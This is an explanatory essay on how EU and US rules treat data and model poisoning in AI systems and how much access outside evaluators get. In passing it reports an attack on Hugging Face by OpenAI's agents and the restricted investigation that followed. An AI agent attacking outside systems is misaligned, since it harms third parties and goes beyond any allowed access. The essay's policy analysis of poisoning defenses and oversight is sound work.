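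Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion attacks. But the article doesn't prescribe a poisoning test or set a poison budget or a maximum attack success rate. For many high-risk uses, the provider may assess its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to repeat its tests.

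These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for some systems and to August 2, 2028, for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

General-purpose models come under other parts of the Act, and an EU code of practice calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels. The lowest, queries and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in abilities might justify the middle level, which is partial access to the model's internals and substantial information. The highest is white-box access and comprehensive information. But the proposal concerns tests of dangerous abilities, many of which an evaluator could complete without examining the training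 data for poison.

American rules are even narrower. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits test for bias. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the definition is so narrow that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger mandatory reporting.

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord isn't legally binding, and the reported terms don't include a poisoning test. That month, Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman,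 Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could watch a poisoning test on the developer's real data and training process if the terms of their access allowed it. Those terms can be restrictive. Goyal and colleagues report that after the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.
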